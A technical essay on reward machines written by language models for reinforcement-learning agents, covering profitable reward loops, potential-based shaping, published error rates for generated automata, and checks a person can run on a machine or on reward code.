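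The conditions are also weaker than the proposition suggests. Suppose a machine gives 1.0 for finishing, and the agent can choose between two routes. The first collects 0.9 in intermediate rewards but reaches the goal only half the time. The second collects nothing on the way and always reaches the goal. There are no loops, and 1.0 is more than 0.9, so both conditions hold. Ignoring discounting, the first route is worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 on average and the second is worth 1.0, so an agent maximizing expected reward would take the first route, even though it fails half the time.

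DoorKey avoids this problem because an agent has to get the key and open the door to reach the goal, so every successful agent earns the intermediate rewards. The guarantee therefore depends on the environment as well as the reward values.

### What discounting does to a loop

Creus Castanyer and colleagues add up the rewards in a loop without discounting, but their agents discount rewards. In DoorKey, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.2. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of −0.2, which is discounted to 0.99 × −0.2 = −0.198, so the agent has a net gain of 0.002. If the agent carries the key for ten steps before dropping it, the net gain rises to about 0.019.

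Repeating the two-step loop forever gives the agent about 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 it would get by picking up the key once and keeping it. So the zero-sum penalty works in DoorKey, although the cancellation is only approximate.

### The loop in the Meta-World machine

The same prompting method produced one machine for the robot-arm tasks in Meta-World. Its states record whether the gripper is near the object (u1), has grasped it (u2), has brought it near the goal (u3) or has finished (u4):

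| States | Forward arrow and its reward | Backward arrow and its reward |
|---|---|---|
| u0 and u1 | the gripper comes near the object: 0.20 | the gripper moves away: −0.20 |
| u0 and u2 | the gripper grasps the object straight away: 0.40 | the gripper lets go: −0.40 |
| u1 and u2 | the gripper grasps the object: 0.40 | none |
| u2 and u3 | the object comes near the goal: 0.80 | the object moves away from the goal: −0.80 |
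| u2 and u4 | the robot completes the task: 1.50 | none |
| u3 and u4 | the robot completes the task: 1.50 | none |

If the robot approaches the object, grasps it and lets go, it gets 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 = +0.20 and the machine returns to u0. The gripper is still next to the object, so the machine moves to u1 at the next step and the robot gets another 0.20.

Each backward arrow exactly cancels the forward arrow between the same two states, so a reviewer who compared the arrows in pairs would miss the fault, which appears only in the loop through all three states. Letting go undoes both the approach and the grasp, but its penalty cancels only the reward for the grasp. Changing that penalty to −0.60 would remove the loop's net gain. If the direct arrow from u0 to u2 also gave 0.60, every loop would total zero. A standard graph algorithm can automatically check a machine for loops with a positive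 total reward.

Whether the loop is worth exploiting depends on how fast the robot can repeat it. Going straight to the goal earns at most 2.90 from the machine. An extra loop of n steps delays these rewards, which reduces their value by at most (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × 2.90 at a discount factor of 0.99. For seven steps, that is 0.197, slightly less than the 0.20 that the loop earns. Counting only the machine's rewards, a robot that could grasp and release within seven steps would earn the most by repeating the loop forever.

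Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not report whether any agent did this. On most of the tasks, their agents succeeded more often than agents with only the sparse reward, so the loop evidently didn't ruin training.

They do report a different problem with the rewards. With the language model's original numbers, agents got stuck in behaviour such as grasping the object without moving it to the goal. A person then rescaled the rewards for some events but did not change the events. The printed numbers are presumably the rescaled ones, in which case the person may have introduced the loop or failed to notice it.

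The penalty for letting go may have contributed to the agents getting stuck. An agent that has just learned to grasp can hold on and lose nothing, or try to move the object and risk dropping it. With the printed numbers, and ignoring what happens afterwards, moving is worthwhile only if 0.80p > 0.40(1 − p), where p is the probability of getting near the goal before dropping the object, so p must exceed one third. If getting near the goal gave only 0.40, p would have to exceed one half. A penalty that prevents profitable loops can therefore discourage exploration that the agent needs, which is hard to foresee from the task description alone.

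### Rewards that always cancel

There is a way to add intermediate rewards without creating these loops. One assigns a number Φ(u), called a potential, to every machine state u. When the machine goes from u to u′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(u, u′) = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u),

where γ is the agent's discount factor. If the machine stays in the same state, the formula still applies with u′ = u. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are γΦ(u₁) − Φ(u₀), then γ²Φ(u₂) − γΦ(u₁), and so on. Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀). If terminal states have a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(u₀) for every finished episode, whatever the agent did. The extra rewards therefore can't make one policy better than another.

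This is potential-based shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward apart from simple rescaling may produce a worse policy, as in the two-route example above.

In DoorKey, with Φ(u0) = 0 and Φ(u1) = 0.2, picking up the key now gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198. Dropping it at the next step gives −0.2, which discounting reduces to −0.198, so the two rewards sum to zero. If the agent holds the key for longer, it loses 0.002 at each step in between, and the discounted sum is still zero.

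ARM-FM's intermediate rewards don't quite act as potential-based shaping, although the paper claims in a proof sketch that they do. Apart from the discounting, an agent that finishes DoorKey keeps the 0.5 it collected on the way, whereas potential-based shaping would subtract it on the last transition.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate or changes during training, as long as every terminal state has a potential of zero when episodes are finite. The potential must also be zero when an episode ends because time runs out. If the agent runs out of time in u1 and the program doesn't reset the potential to zero, the agent keeps some reward for partial progress.

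Wiewiora explains the guarantee another way in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A Q-learning agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them, provided the second agent's value estimates start at the potential instead of at zero. The shaping is thus a first guess about which states are promising. A bad guess can waste time, but the agent can unlearn it.

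### Computing the potentials from the machine

In Parac and Ardon's system, the language model has almost no freedom over the rewards. It must use 1 for reaching the accepting state, −1 for any transition that leaves that state, and 0 for intermediate transitions. A repeating task, such as visiting three triangles over and over, has no accepting state, and the machine gives 1 for each completed cycle. This loop has a positive total reward, but repeating it is the task, so ARM-FM's first condition makes sense only for tasks that end.

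A program then calculates a value v(u) for each machine state, using an algorithm called value iteration. It ignores the environment and treats the machine as a small board game in which the player can choose any arrow:

v(u) = max γ_M · (r + v(u′)),

where the maximum is over all arrows out of u, r is the arrow's reward and u′ is the state it leads to. Terminal states have a value of 0, and γ_M is a separate discount factor for machine transitions.

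For DoorKey, we can discard GPT-4o's numbers and keep only a reward of 1 for reaching the green square. With γ_M = 0.9, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

- u2 (door opened): 0.9 × (1 + 0) = 0.9
- u1 (key in hand): 0.9 × (0 + 0.9) = 0.81
- u0 (no key): 0.9 × (0 + 0.81) = 0.729

These values are the potentials. With an agent discount factor of 0.99, which Parac and Ardon use, they give the following rewards:

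| What happens | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| picks up the key | 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.729 | +0.073 |
| opens the door | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 | +0.081 |
| reaches the green square | 0.99 × 0 − 0.9 | −0.9 |
| drops the key | 0.99 × 0.729 − 0.81 | −0.088 |
| any other step without the key | 0.99 × 0.729 − 0.729 | −0.007 |
| any other step with the key | 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.008 |
| any other step after opening the door | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 | −0.009 |

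At the step in the third row, the agent receives the task reward of 1 as well as the −0.9, for a total of 0.1. Picking up the key and immediately dropping it gives 0.0729 − 0.99 × 0.0883 ≈ −0.0145, which is exactly what the agent would get by wasting two steps without the key.

γ_M has to be lower than the agent's own discount factor. Parac and Ardon's reason is that one machine transition usually takes many steps in the environment. The arithmetic also shows what happens if the two are equal. With 0.99 for both, u1 is worth 0.9801 and u0 is worth 0.99 × 0.9801, so the reward for picking up the key is 0.99 × 0.9801 − 0.99 × 0.9801 = 0. The agent would get nothing for progress, only a small penalty for every step without it.

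Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced this use of value iteration, with a slightly different formula and one discount factor throughout. For the task of delivering coffee without breaking a decoration, they use a discount factor of 0.9, and the states before and after fetching the coffee have values of 0.9 and 1.0. Their shaping rewards correspond to using the negatives of these values as potentials. The agent gets 0.09 for each idle step before it has the coffee and 0.1 for each one afterwards, so it has a slight incentive to fetch it.

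This version also gives the agent 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that they can't avoid this by giving good and bad endings different potentials, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential. Delivering the coffee still earns 1 more than breaking a decoration at the same point, as in the original task, but a person checking the numbers might reasonably think that the machine rewards breaking decorations.

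Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried both positive and negative potentials and found that positive ones also work and give rewards that are easier to interpret. With positive potentials, the penalty for breaking a decoration is 0.9 or 1.0. Both versions have the same optimal policy, so the more interpretable rewards are an advantage when a person has to review the machine.

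### Whether computed rewards help in practice

The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, so an agent may not find that policy sooner, or at all, within a limited training run.

Toro Icarte and colleagues found that shaping helped ordinary Q-learning in two grid worlds, as well as a version that reuses each experience for every machine state. But it made a hierarchical method worse, for reasons they could not identify. In a continuous environment where the agent steers into moving coloured balls, shaping made every method perform worse when one network had to learn all ten tasks.

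*RECREG* (2026), a study of agents that must obey safety rules, found something similar. In one setting, potentials computed from the automaton made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With a different shaping scheme, adapted from a method for replaying cycles in the automaton, learning was more stable and the agent reached the optimum.

Mixed results like these may be one reason why engineers often use shaping rewards that are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler rewards of this kind.

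### Rewarding progress between transitions

Even with shaping, an agent that hasn't found the key gets the same reward at every step, whether it is walking towards the key or away from it. Parac and Ardon fill this gap with Generative Value Learning (GVL), a method that shows a vision-language model the frames of an episode in random order and asks for a completion percentage for each. They ask about one event at a time, such as reaching a red object. The result is a progress estimate between 0 and 1 for every arrow, and they use it to interpolate between the values of the machine states:

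V(s, u) = max [(1 − progress) · v(u) + progress · (r + γ · v(u′))]

In DoorKey, an agent judged to be halfway to the key would have a potential of 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.81 ≈ 0.765, compared with 0.729 at the start. It would therefore receive a small reward for each step toward the key.

They compared four reward signals in GeoGrid, where the event labels are nearly perfect:

| Reward signal | Result |
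|---|---|
| The machine's sparse reward alone | slowest of the basic signals |
| Sparse reward plus potentials from value iteration | learns faster than with the sparse reward |
| The same plus GVL's progress estimates | can learn faster early on, but noise can reduce final success, as on the Sequence task |
| The same with the true progress in place of GVL's estimates | faster early learning, but not on Logic and Safety |

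In the Sequence task, the agent visits a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. The progress estimates did not bring the same benefit on Logic and Safety. Parac and Ardon attribute this to how they handle transitions that require two events together. They take the smaller of the two events' progress estimates, which can be far too high as an estimate for both together.

This can happen in the Safety task, where the agent needs a red object that is not a triangle. When the agent is one step from the red triangle, its progress towards "red" is high and "not on a triangle" is still true, so the smaller estimate is also high. The potential then draws the agent towards an object that would make it fail. Since this is still potential-based shaping, the optimal policy doesn't change, but the agent has to learn to ignore the signal.

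In the main experiments, adding GVL made no substantial difference to final success. The success rate for putting the cube in the drawer and opening the window fell from 0.73 to 0.65. The rate for closing and locking the drawer and the window rose from 0.53 to 0.58, a small change compared with the variation between runs. The progress estimates also took about as much computing time as labelling the events. For most tasks, value iteration over the machine seems to be the better choice, since it takes a fraction of a second and needs no vision model.

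### Ranking episodes instead of choosing numbers

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, argue that even with a formal specification, rewards often need calibration to prevent unintended behaviour. Their system uses the automaton only to judge which of two episodes is better. One way to score an episode is

score = w_s × (subgoals completed in the right order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

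with w_s much larger than w_d. The system then trains a separate reward function so that the better episode in each pair gets the higher total, and the agent learns from that function. The sizes of the scores don't matter as long as they put the episodes in the right order.

They report that this outperformed a reward machine that gave 1 for every transition that made progress and −0.1 for every step. The result shows an advantage over one simple choice of rewards, but not over value iteration.

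Ranking still requires someone to choose a distance measure, and the convergence proof assumes that the rankings agree with the true goal and that the trained reward function reproduces them. More importantly for auditing, the agent no longer trains on the few numbers written on the transitions. A reviewer could find the Meta-World loop by adding up three of those numbers, but can't check a trained reward function that way.

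## How often generated automata are wrong, and in what ways

A short program can calculate suitable rewards for a machine, but only if the language model got the states and transitions right. Published error rates for states and transitions range from 0% to more than 80%. The tests used automata of very different sizes, gave the models different amounts of help, and checked the answers in different ways.

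### Twelve tasks with an expert's machine for comparison

Parac, Ardon and colleagues found the lowest error rates. They tested Gemma-4-31B on twelve tasks, with ten attempts at each. Splitting the tasks into sub-goals and giving the model an expert's events produced correct machines in all 120 attempts. When the model also chose the events itself, 114 of the 120 machines were correct.

The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions out of the same state could apply at once. Three were for picking up six objects in order of colour in MiniWorld-Pickup, one was for picking up a ball, a box and another ball, and two were for opening the drawer and the window. Every well-formed machine Gemma wrote was therefore correct. A program can detect a malformed machine without knowing anything about the task, so a working system could discard these six and ask for new ones.

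A program compared each machine with an expert's by listing, for both, every sequence of up to 15 labels whose last label completes the task, and checking that the two lists matched. This comparison ignores the rewards, which matters little here because the prompt fixes them. Two 11-state machines could in principle agree on all sequences of up to 15 labels and differ on a longer one, but an ordinary wrong transition would show up in a much shorter sequence.

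A bigger reservation is that Parac, Ardon and colleagues add a list of "physical constraints" to the prompt for each environment, and some of these are advice on how to design the machine. The MiniWorld-Pickup list includes an instruction to add a rejecting transition for every pickup that comes out of order, and the GeoGrid list includes one to make the last required visit lead straight to the accepting state. Someone would have to write new advice for a new environment, and ten attempts at each of twelve tasks are weaker evidence about other tasks than about those twelve.

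### A thousand tasks scored by another language model

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested far more tasks, 1,000 from XLand-MiniGrid, but had no expert machines for comparison. XLand-MiniGrid generates small grid puzzles by combining goals with rules that the agent has to discover. In one puzzle, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square creates a red circle, which the agent then has to move to a green goal. Open-weight models of several sizes from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote the machine, the Python functions and the instructions for each task, and nobody corrected the machines by hand. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, judged whether the results were correct. Larger models produced valid machines much more reliably than smaller ones.

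A judge of this kind can easily check whether every transition leads to a declared state and every event has a function. It is less likely to detect a function that returns True at the wrong time, as is_door_in_env_open would in a level with two doors. It may also miss that the machine lacks an event it needs. In the pyramid puzzle, a yellow circle can make the task unsolvable, and a machine with no event for it still looks complete. The judge also belongs to the same family as some of the models it scored, so it may make the same mistakes.

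Training an agent is a better test, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained on at most ten of these tasks at once. Running each machine on recorded episodes would take less computation, and would show whether it reaches its final state exactly when the simulator reports success. This would need some successful episodes of every task, which a scripted solver could perhaps provide.

### Where a person had to step in

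For the machines that GPT-4o wrote, Creus Castanyer and colleagues recorded what a person had to correct:

| Environment | What the person corrected |
|---|---|
| DoorKey | nothing |
| UnlockPickup | no transition for dropping the key |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | nothing |
| KeyCorridor | too few intermediate rewards |
| Craftium | nothing |
| Meta-World | the sizes of the rewards |

Three of the six machines needed a correction, even though a second model was available as a critic. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, and a machine that nobody corrected may still contain errors. Even after a person corrected KeyCorridor by asking for more rewards, the final machine had no transition for dropping the key, the same omission someone had to fix in UnlockPickup.

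### Larger automata and unfamiliar problems

The highest error rates come from *Beyond Memorization*, a January 2026 benchmark in which a model must write an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that fit a description, such as "all strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a". The benchmark doesn't involve rewards, but the task is the same as writing a task automaton, with letters in place of event labels and strings in place of traces.

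The benchmark has 90 problems from textbooks and websites and 180 new ones. People wrote 60 of the new problems by combining several constraints. For the other 120, a program generated a random automaton and converted it into a regular expression, which is often long and deeply nested. These are the percentages of correct automata:

| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
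|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, direct request | 84.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| New, direct request | 20.7 | 59.1 | 29.3 |
| New, "think step by step" | 16.7 | 51.9 | 23.3 |
| New, "think step by step" with one worked example | 19.3 | 55.9 | 28.1 |
| New, four textbook construction methods | 24.1 | often timed out | 54.0 |

Most of these percentages don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 90 or 180, so they are best read as approximate. All three models answered all 50 factual questions about automata correctly, so ignorance of the definitions doesn't explain their failures.

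Prompting the models to think step by step made the results worse, perhaps because GPT-5.1 and Gemini had nowhere to write down their steps. The prompt told the models to think internally and output only the finished automaton, and the experimenters had not switched on any special reasoning mode. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, perhaps because the version they used is built to reason before it answers. On the ordered six-object task in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the reasoning model o3 was always right and GPT-4o never was, which fits this explanation.

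*Beyond Memorization* attributes the drop on new problems to memorization, arguing that the models had seen the familiar ones during training. Memorization may be part of the reason, but the new problems are also harder. The paper's main example compares the language above with a new one in which the fourth-to-last letter must be a and "bb" must never come before an a. All three models got the familiar language right and the new one wrong. But the smallest automaton for the familiar language has 8 states, while the new one needs 17, so the models may have failed because the new language was unfamiliar, because it needed a larger automaton, or both.

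The benchmark classes 41 of the new problems as easy, 65 as medium and 74 as hard. A generated problem is easy if its automaton has at most 5 states and hard if it has at least 13. Handwritten problems are classed by their number of constraints, and those with five or more are hard.

When a model gave a wrong answer to the direct request, it received up to three hints. The first listed strings that its automaton wrongly accepted or rejected. The next said whether the model had misread the language or made a mistake in the states or transitions, and the last described the exact error. Here are the percentages of wrong answers that the first hint fixed, with the percentages still wrong after all three hints in brackets:

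| Difficulty | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 (0) | 85 (0) | 57 (0) |
| Medium | 10 (38) | 39 (20) | 49 (26) |
| Hard | 31 (54) | 53 (39) | 32 (45) |

The models eventually corrected every easy automaton, so a few example traces may be enough to repair a small machine. On hard problems, they failed to fix between two fifths and just over half of the errors, even when told explicitly what was wrong. All three models date from 2025, so current models may do better.

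The correctness check was also weaker than it could have been, so some wrong automata may have passed, which would make the true error rates slightly higher. A program tested each automaton on every string of up to six letters and on 2,000 random longer ones, and two people inspected it. For a two-letter alphabet, there are about 65,000 strings of 7 to 15 letters, so the random sample covered about 3% of them.

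### Why the error rates differ so much

Most reward machines in this field are small. The ones Creus Castanyer and colleagues print have four to six states and mostly form a chain, so they would count as easy or at the lower end of medium in the benchmark. The largest machine required in the tests by Parac, Ardon and colleagues has about 11 states. The benchmark's hard problems start at 13 states, and each state needs a transition for every letter because there is no "else" line.

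The same model could look reliable in one test and poor in another just because the second test requires larger machines. Suppose a model gets each transition right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It would write a machine with four transitions correctly 92% of the time, but one with 26 transitions, the minimum for 13 states and two letters, only 59% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since one misreading can spoil many transitions, so these percentages are only illustrative.

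The type of constraint matters too. A rule about the fourth-to-last letter requires the automaton to remember the last four letters, because the string might end at any moment. Few robot or game tasks work like this. These tasks usually end when the agent achieves something, so the machine only has to remember what is left to do. The model can also apply common sense to keys and doors, but not to arbitrary letters such as a and b.

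Gemma's results are therefore the better guide for a short chain of subgoals, while the benchmark is a useful warning about long specifications with several rules that affect one another, such as a set of traffic laws.

### Malformed machines

*Beyond Memorization* lists six kinds of error, but two of them concern particular textbook methods of building an automaton. For reward machines, sorting errors by their effect on training is more useful.

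A malformed machine has no definite behaviour for at least one input. Suppose a state in MiniWorld-Pickup has one arrow for "red object picked up" and another for "box picked up", leading to different states. If the agent picks up a red box, both arrows apply. A program that checks for such conflicts rejects the machine, but one that doesn't check takes whichever arrow comes first in the file. Training then runs normally, but the reward depends on the order of the lines.

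Four of Gemma's six malformed machines were for MiniWorld-Pickup. One possible cause is that the constraints in the prompt use the expert's symbols, such as r&x for a red box, which may not exist in the vocabulary the model generated. However, the GeoGrid prompt also uses the expert's symbols in its constraints, and all 40 GeoGrid machines were correct.

### Missing transitions for lost progress

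In UnlockPickup, GPT-4o's first machine moved forward when the agent picked up the key and had no way back. The corrected version appears to be the one printed under the name UnlockToUnlock, because the paper quotes one of its transitions as part of the UnlockPickup machine:

| From | Event | To | Reward | In the first draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (no key) | got_y_key | u1 | 0.1 | presumably |
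| u1 (key in hand) | door_y_opened | u2 | 0.2 | presumably |
| u1 (key in hand) | lost_y_key | u0 | −0.1 | no |

Without the last row, an agent that drops the key stays in u1, where it is still instructed to open the door and gets no reward for picking the key up again. Training would probably then produce many episodes in which the agent earns the reward for the key but not the one for the door. The same pattern appears when the machine is correct but the door is hard to reach, so someone has to watch the episodes to find the cause.

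This error often slows training but doesn't prevent the agent from learning. The final machine for KeyCorridor has the same gap, yet the agent still learned to solve the level. The later rewards require the key, so the agent has a reason to keep it.

### Too few intermediate states, or too many

KeyCorridor's first machine had a different problem, which no test of equivalence would count as an error. A machine that pays only at the end can accept exactly the right traces and still leave the agent without guidance. The reward then stays near zero for a long time, just as it does with a sparse reward. After a person suggested rewarding progress through doors, GPT-4o produced this chain:

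| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | on the purple door without a key | u1 | 0.1 |
| u1 | has the key | u2 | 0.2 |
| u2 | on the purple door with the key | u3 | 0.25 |
| u2 or u3 | opened the red door | u4 | 0.5 |

The extra states help only if the key is behind the purple door. If the key were in another room, an agent could fetch it and open the red door while the machine stayed in u0, because picking up the key has no effect on the machine until the agent has stood on the purple door. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues' test when it added an intersection to the car's route. Such mistakes turn an unnecessary milestone into a requirement, so the agent gets no reward for a good solution that skips it.

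GPT-5.1's answer to the benchmark's 17-state problem is an extreme case of rejecting good solutions. The string "aaaa" should be accepted, since its fourth-to-last letter is a and it contains no b, but the automaton rejects every string made up only of a's. An agent that completed the task with such a string would never receive the final reward. Errors like this are at least easy to notice if the environment also reports success, because the agent succeeds but the machine gives no reward.

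### Accepting too much

The opposite error is more dangerous, because it can look like successful training. One regular expression in the benchmark describes all strings of at least two letters that end in a. A model interpreted this as "ends in a" and forgot about the length. As a robot task, with a for the charger and b for a room, the robot has to make at least two stops and finish at the charger:

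| Automaton | State | Charger | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | q0 (start) | q1 | q1 |
| Correct | q1 | q2, accepting | q1 |
| Too permissive | p0 (start) | p1, accepting | p0 |

Only these rows matter if accepting ends the episode. With the permissive automaton, the robot can drive straight to the charger and collect the final reward. Discounting favours early rewards, so training pushes the agent toward this shortcut. The reward from the machine rises quickly, and only a separate measure of success will show that the robot isn't doing the task.

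*Beyond Memorization* reports that models often checked their automata on strings that should be accepted and neglected those that should be rejected. Such checks can't detect an automaton that accepts strings it should reject. To catch this error in a reward machine, a reviewer would need traces of failed or incomplete attempts as well as successful ones.

### Constraints that get lost in combination

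A model may handle two rules correctly on their own but omit one when it combines them, as Grok did in its answer to the 17-state problem. Its automaton enters a dead state, from which it can never accept, after reading "bb" at the start of a string. But it accepts "abba", which also has "bb" before an a. Grok applied the rule at the start of the string but left it out of the later states.

The same thing can happen with the coffee task. Suppose the model includes a transition to failure for stepping on a decoration in the state "no coffee yet" but omits it from the state "coffee in hand". An agent would learn to avoid decorations on the way to the coffee but walk over them on the way to the office. The error would be hard to notice early in training, when the agent rarely reaches the coffee. Violations would become common only as the agent got better at the task.

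A program that combines separate automata can't make this mistake. In the benchmark problem, an automaton for the rule about the fourth-to-last letter needs 16 states, and one for the rule about "bb" needs 4. If both are correct, an ordinary algorithm can intersect them and reduce the result to the 17 states.

### Needless states

The smallest correct automaton for that problem has 17 states. GPT-5.1's had 33 and Grok's had 29. Gemini's had 16, too few to be correct, and no transition led to one of them.

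An unreachable state has no effect on training. A duplicate state that the agent can reach doesn't change which traces earn a reward, but it can slow training because the agent treats it as a new situation and may have to learn the same behaviour again. On the office floor with 108 squares, each duplicate adds 108 pairs of position and machine state. A policy that takes descriptions of the machine states as input can avoid some of this relearning if the duplicates have similar descriptions.

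Standard algorithms remove unreachable states and merge duplicate ones. For a reward machine, they must also compare rewards, since two states with the same future transitions may still give different rewards.

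## Reviewing a generated machine by hand, compared with reviewing reward code

A program can merge duplicate states, but someone who understands the task has to read the machine to judge whether, for example, opening a red door finishes the task or is only a step toward it. The six machines that Creus Castanyer and colleagues print for ARM-FM have 35 arrows in total, not counting the "else" lines, so one person can read them all carefully in well under an hour, and would find serious faults in at least three.

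### A procedure for reading a machine

The reviewer needs the task description, the machine and the labelling functions, and can then make these checks:

1. **States.** Mark the initial state, then every state that an arrow leads to from a marked state, until there is nothing left to mark. Every marked state should be on the declared list, and every declared state should end up marked.
2. **Rewards.** For each reward, find the transition with the same starting state, event and next state.
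3. **Ending.** For each arrow into the final state, describe a situation in which it fires and ask whether the task is complete at that moment.
4. **Lost progress.** For each state, write down what the agent has achieved so far and what could undo it. There should be an arrow back, or a good reason for not having one.
5. **Labelling functions.** Cover up the function's name, read the code, and say in plain words when it returns True. Then compare this with the name, and ask what the code assumes about the level.

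The first two checks require no knowledge of the task, so a short script can do them more reliably than a person. The instructions for ARM-FM's critic include looking for unreachable states but not matching rewards to transitions. The other checks need a person, or a formal statement of the task that a model checker can use. Adding up the rewards around every loop is also useful, and would reveal the profitable loop in the Meta-World machine.

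### What the procedure finds in the ARM-FM machines

| Machine | States | Rewards | Ending | Lost progress | Labelling functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct for one door |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | correct | correct | correct | the ball can block the door again | correct for one door |
| UnlockToUnlock | correct | correct | can end before the agent has the ball | correct | one tests for a fixed strip of columns |
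| KeyCorridor | correct | correct | ends at the door | no arrow for dropping the key | fixed colours, one unused function |
| Craftium | u4 undeclared | three of four have no transition | correct | no arrows back | not printed |
| Meta-World | correct | correct | correct | no arrow from u3 for losing the grip | not printed |

The Craftium machine has the two faults that a script would catch. Repairing it would mean declaring u4 and moving three of the rewards to the transitions from u1 to u2, u2 to u3 and u3 to u4.

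The UnlockToUnlock machine ends too early. Once the agent has opened the second door, the machine is in u4, which has two transitions to the final state. One gives a reward of 1.0 when the agent picks up a ball, and the other gives 0.3 when the agent enters the goal room. If the ball is in that room, the agent will normally enter before it can pick up the ball, so the machine gives the 0.3 and never the 1.0. A successful run would then earn 0.9 from the machine instead of 1.6.

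The function for entering the room returns True whenever the agent's horizontal position is below 5, without checking for a room. This works if the goal room occupies the leftmost five columns, but it would not detect the goal room in a mirror image of the level. The condition is labeled in a comment as an "example check" for those columns. Although the prompt prohibited comments, this one is the clearest sign that the condition may be a placeholder.

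In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key, unlock the right door and reach a goal. The machine enters its final state when the door opens, so it gives no reward for reaching the goal. The printed code includes a function called reached_goal that no transition uses. This breaks the critic's rule against unused functions, and the function may be left over from an earlier draft that ended at the goal. The events also refer to a purple door and a red door, so if the level chose new colours for each episode, the machine would often stay in u0 throughout.

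### Whether the agents trained on these faults

The paper doesn't show whether the code that ran had the same faults as the printed code. The Craftium code that ran probably didn't, since the agent learned the whole task.

The results for UnlockToUnlock and KeyCorridor don't settle the question, because the agents received the environment's own reward as well as the machine's. If the machine leads an agent into the right room and then gives no further reward, the agent can still learn the last part from the environment's reward. In UnlockToUnlock, the agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards, and its success rate rose sharply afterwards. Either the printed machine or a corrected one could have produced that pattern.

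These faults take minutes to find, but they were published anyway, even though a second model had acted as critic and a person had stepped in to improve the KeyCorridor machine. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the generated machines as "both interpretable and easily modifiable", which seems fair. But a readable format only helps if somebody reads the final version, and people have less reason to do so once the agent has learned the task.

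It would also help if the training program saved the exact machine and functions it loaded, so that the reviewer reads the version the agent trains on.

### How language models write reward code

The main alternative is to have the language model write reward code. An early example is *LARG2, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 wrote part of the reward function for a robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. People wrote the part common to all tasks, such as the bonus for lifting an object.

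The system runs the generated function on placeholder inputs and sends any error message back to the model so it can fix the code. It then asks the model to write tests for the function. The prompt limits these tests to checking whether the reward is correctly positive or negative, so a reward 100 times too large would pass. Because the same model writes the function and the tests, it may misunderstand the task in the same way both times.

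*Text2Reward* (2023) uses a language model to write code that gives rewards throughout a task, such as pushing a chair to a marked position. The model receives the goal and a compact Python description of the environment. The paper claims "high interpretability" for the resulting code.

*Eureka* (2023) relies on training to evaluate the code. It reports that a first attempt may not run, and that code which does run may be a poor guide to the task. The system therefore repeats these steps:

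1. The language model writes several reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy with each one and scores the policy with a separate fitness function, which measures success at the actual task.
3. It adds the best reward function and feedback on its performance to the next prompt.

Later systems are designed to make this search more efficient. According to the review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CARD uses feedback on code and trajectories to avoid a full training run after every revision, R* searches for the reward's structure separately from its numerical parameters, and RF-Agent uses a tree search that keeps information about earlier candidates.

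Training can reveal problems that a reviewer would probably miss, such as the Meta-World robot that grasped the object and then stopped. But testing every candidate this way adds a lot of training. In an example from the review, a system tests 20 candidates for 10,000 steps each and then trains the final policy for 100,000 steps. The total is 300,000 steps, three times as many as the final run alone. Someone also has to write a correct fitness function, which may be easy for "the chair is on the mark" and hard for "the robot behaved safely".

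The review also describes common faults in generated reward code. The model may get the direction of an axis wrong, treat a local observation as the state of the whole environment, or write an auxiliary term so large that it effectively replaces the task. The worst faults raise no error and reward the wrong physical quantity. Reward machines don't prevent these faults, since labelling functions can also have the wrong axis.

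### DoorKey written as reward code

This Python function gives the same rewards as the DoorKey machine. It calls three functions that do the same tests as GPT-4o's labelling functions:

```python
def reward(env, mem):
    r = 0.0
    if mem.opened:
        if at_goal(env) and not mem.done:
            r = 1.0
            mem.done = True
    elif mem.had_key and door_open(env):
        r = 0.3
        mem.opened = True
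    elif has_key(env) and not mem.had_key:
        r = 0.2
        mem.had_key = True
    elif mem.had_key and not has_key(env):
        r = -0.2
        mem.had_key = False
    return r
```

The object mem stores three true-or-false values, all false at the start of an episode. Only four of their eight possible combinations can occur, and these correspond to u0, u1, u2 and u3. A reviewer has to follow the assignments to discover this, whereas the machine lists its four states.

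| What the reviewer wants to know | In the machine | In the reward code |
|---|---|---|
| What stages does the task have? | read the list of states | work out which combinations of stored values can occur |
| Can the agent earn a reward twice? | look for a loop through that arrow | find every line that sets or clears the relevant values |
| What is the most the agent can earn? | add up the rewards along each path | work out the stages first, then add |
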